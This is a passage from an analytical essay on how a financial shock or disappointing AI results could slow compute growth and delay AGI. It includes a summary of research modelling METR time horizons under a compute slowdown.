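Disappointing results delay AGI and also provide evidence about how hard it is to build, whereas the credit shock only delays it. If the forecaster had already accounted for the results before companies cut their budgets, the average would have been 3.6 years, and the cut alone would have raised it to 7.2.

In this example, slower spending matters more than the bad news about difficulty, but only because the cut is permanent. If credit recovers after two years and spending returns to its earlier pace, AGI arrives after an average of four years, only one year late. Disappointing results may keep investors away for longer than two years.

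A forecaster can often tell a credit shock from disappointing AI results by looking at which companies cut spending first. After a credit shock, companies that depend on borrowing should cut more than those with plenty of cash, and businesses outside AI should have trouble borrowing too. If AI results are the problem, even companies with cash should cut. A third possibility is that the models keep improving but customers won't pay enough for them. Investors would then have good reason to leave, but their departure would be weak evidence of how much compute AGI needs.

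A cut in spending reduces compute by a smaller proportion, because existing chips keep running. Suppose developers have 100 units of compute, a quarter of which wears out each year. If they buy 60 new units, they end the year with 135, and if they halve that purchase to 30, they still have 105. Cloud companies with idle chips might also lower their prices, which would help any developer that still had money.

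Developers can also protect training by diverting chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that they could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. The article mainly argues that growth may slow even without a financial crisis, because bigger projects take longer to build. It assumes that each further tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year of lead time, which would delay one very large computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

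One rough estimate of a bubble's effect is much smaller. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that if a bubble bursts, models in 2031 might have as little as a third of the compute in an optimistic projection of 200- to 400-fold growth. If that growth takes five or six years, a threefold shortfall is a delay of about one year.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

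Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, a developer uses compute both to train models and to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. When compute grows more slowly, training runs grow more slowly and so does the supply of experiments. If both uses of compute grow at the rate g, then

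growth of time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here k is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. The ratio λ/β is the long-run percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in experimental compute, and it is smaller when new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that k is about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The main result is that, whatever the exact values of k and λ/β, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon as long as both values stay constant.

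To check whether k is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use much the same training method, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute but showed some sign of leveling off among the largest models. The researchers didn't consider the evidence decisive because it came from only two families.

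They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown is much milder than a funding collapse, but the formula still gives some long delays.

| Milestone | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, if k falls as compute grows | 50% | 7 years |
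| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because AI has to cover more of the distance to them after the slowdown starts.

These dates are already too late because Whitfill and colleagues used the slower trend from 2019 to 2025. The best models have since reached a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about a work week, so a slowdown can no longer delay that milestone.

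The formula can still give a rough estimate of the effect from today's starting point. At the current pace, AI would reach a horizon of one work year in about 20 months, in mid-2028. If compute growth halved immediately, the pace would halve too, and AI would take about 40 months, until spring 2030. If compute growth halved at the end of 2027, AI would get there in early 2029, because it would already have made most of the progress.

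The model assumes that compute for experiments, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

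AI systems that do research could make a bigger difference. If they made research labor grow as fast as compute did before the slowdown, and that growth continued afterward, the same formula would give a reduction of only about a third. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes this case more plausible than it was in 2025. But these systems run on chips, so a compute shortage would also slow how fast their numbers grow.
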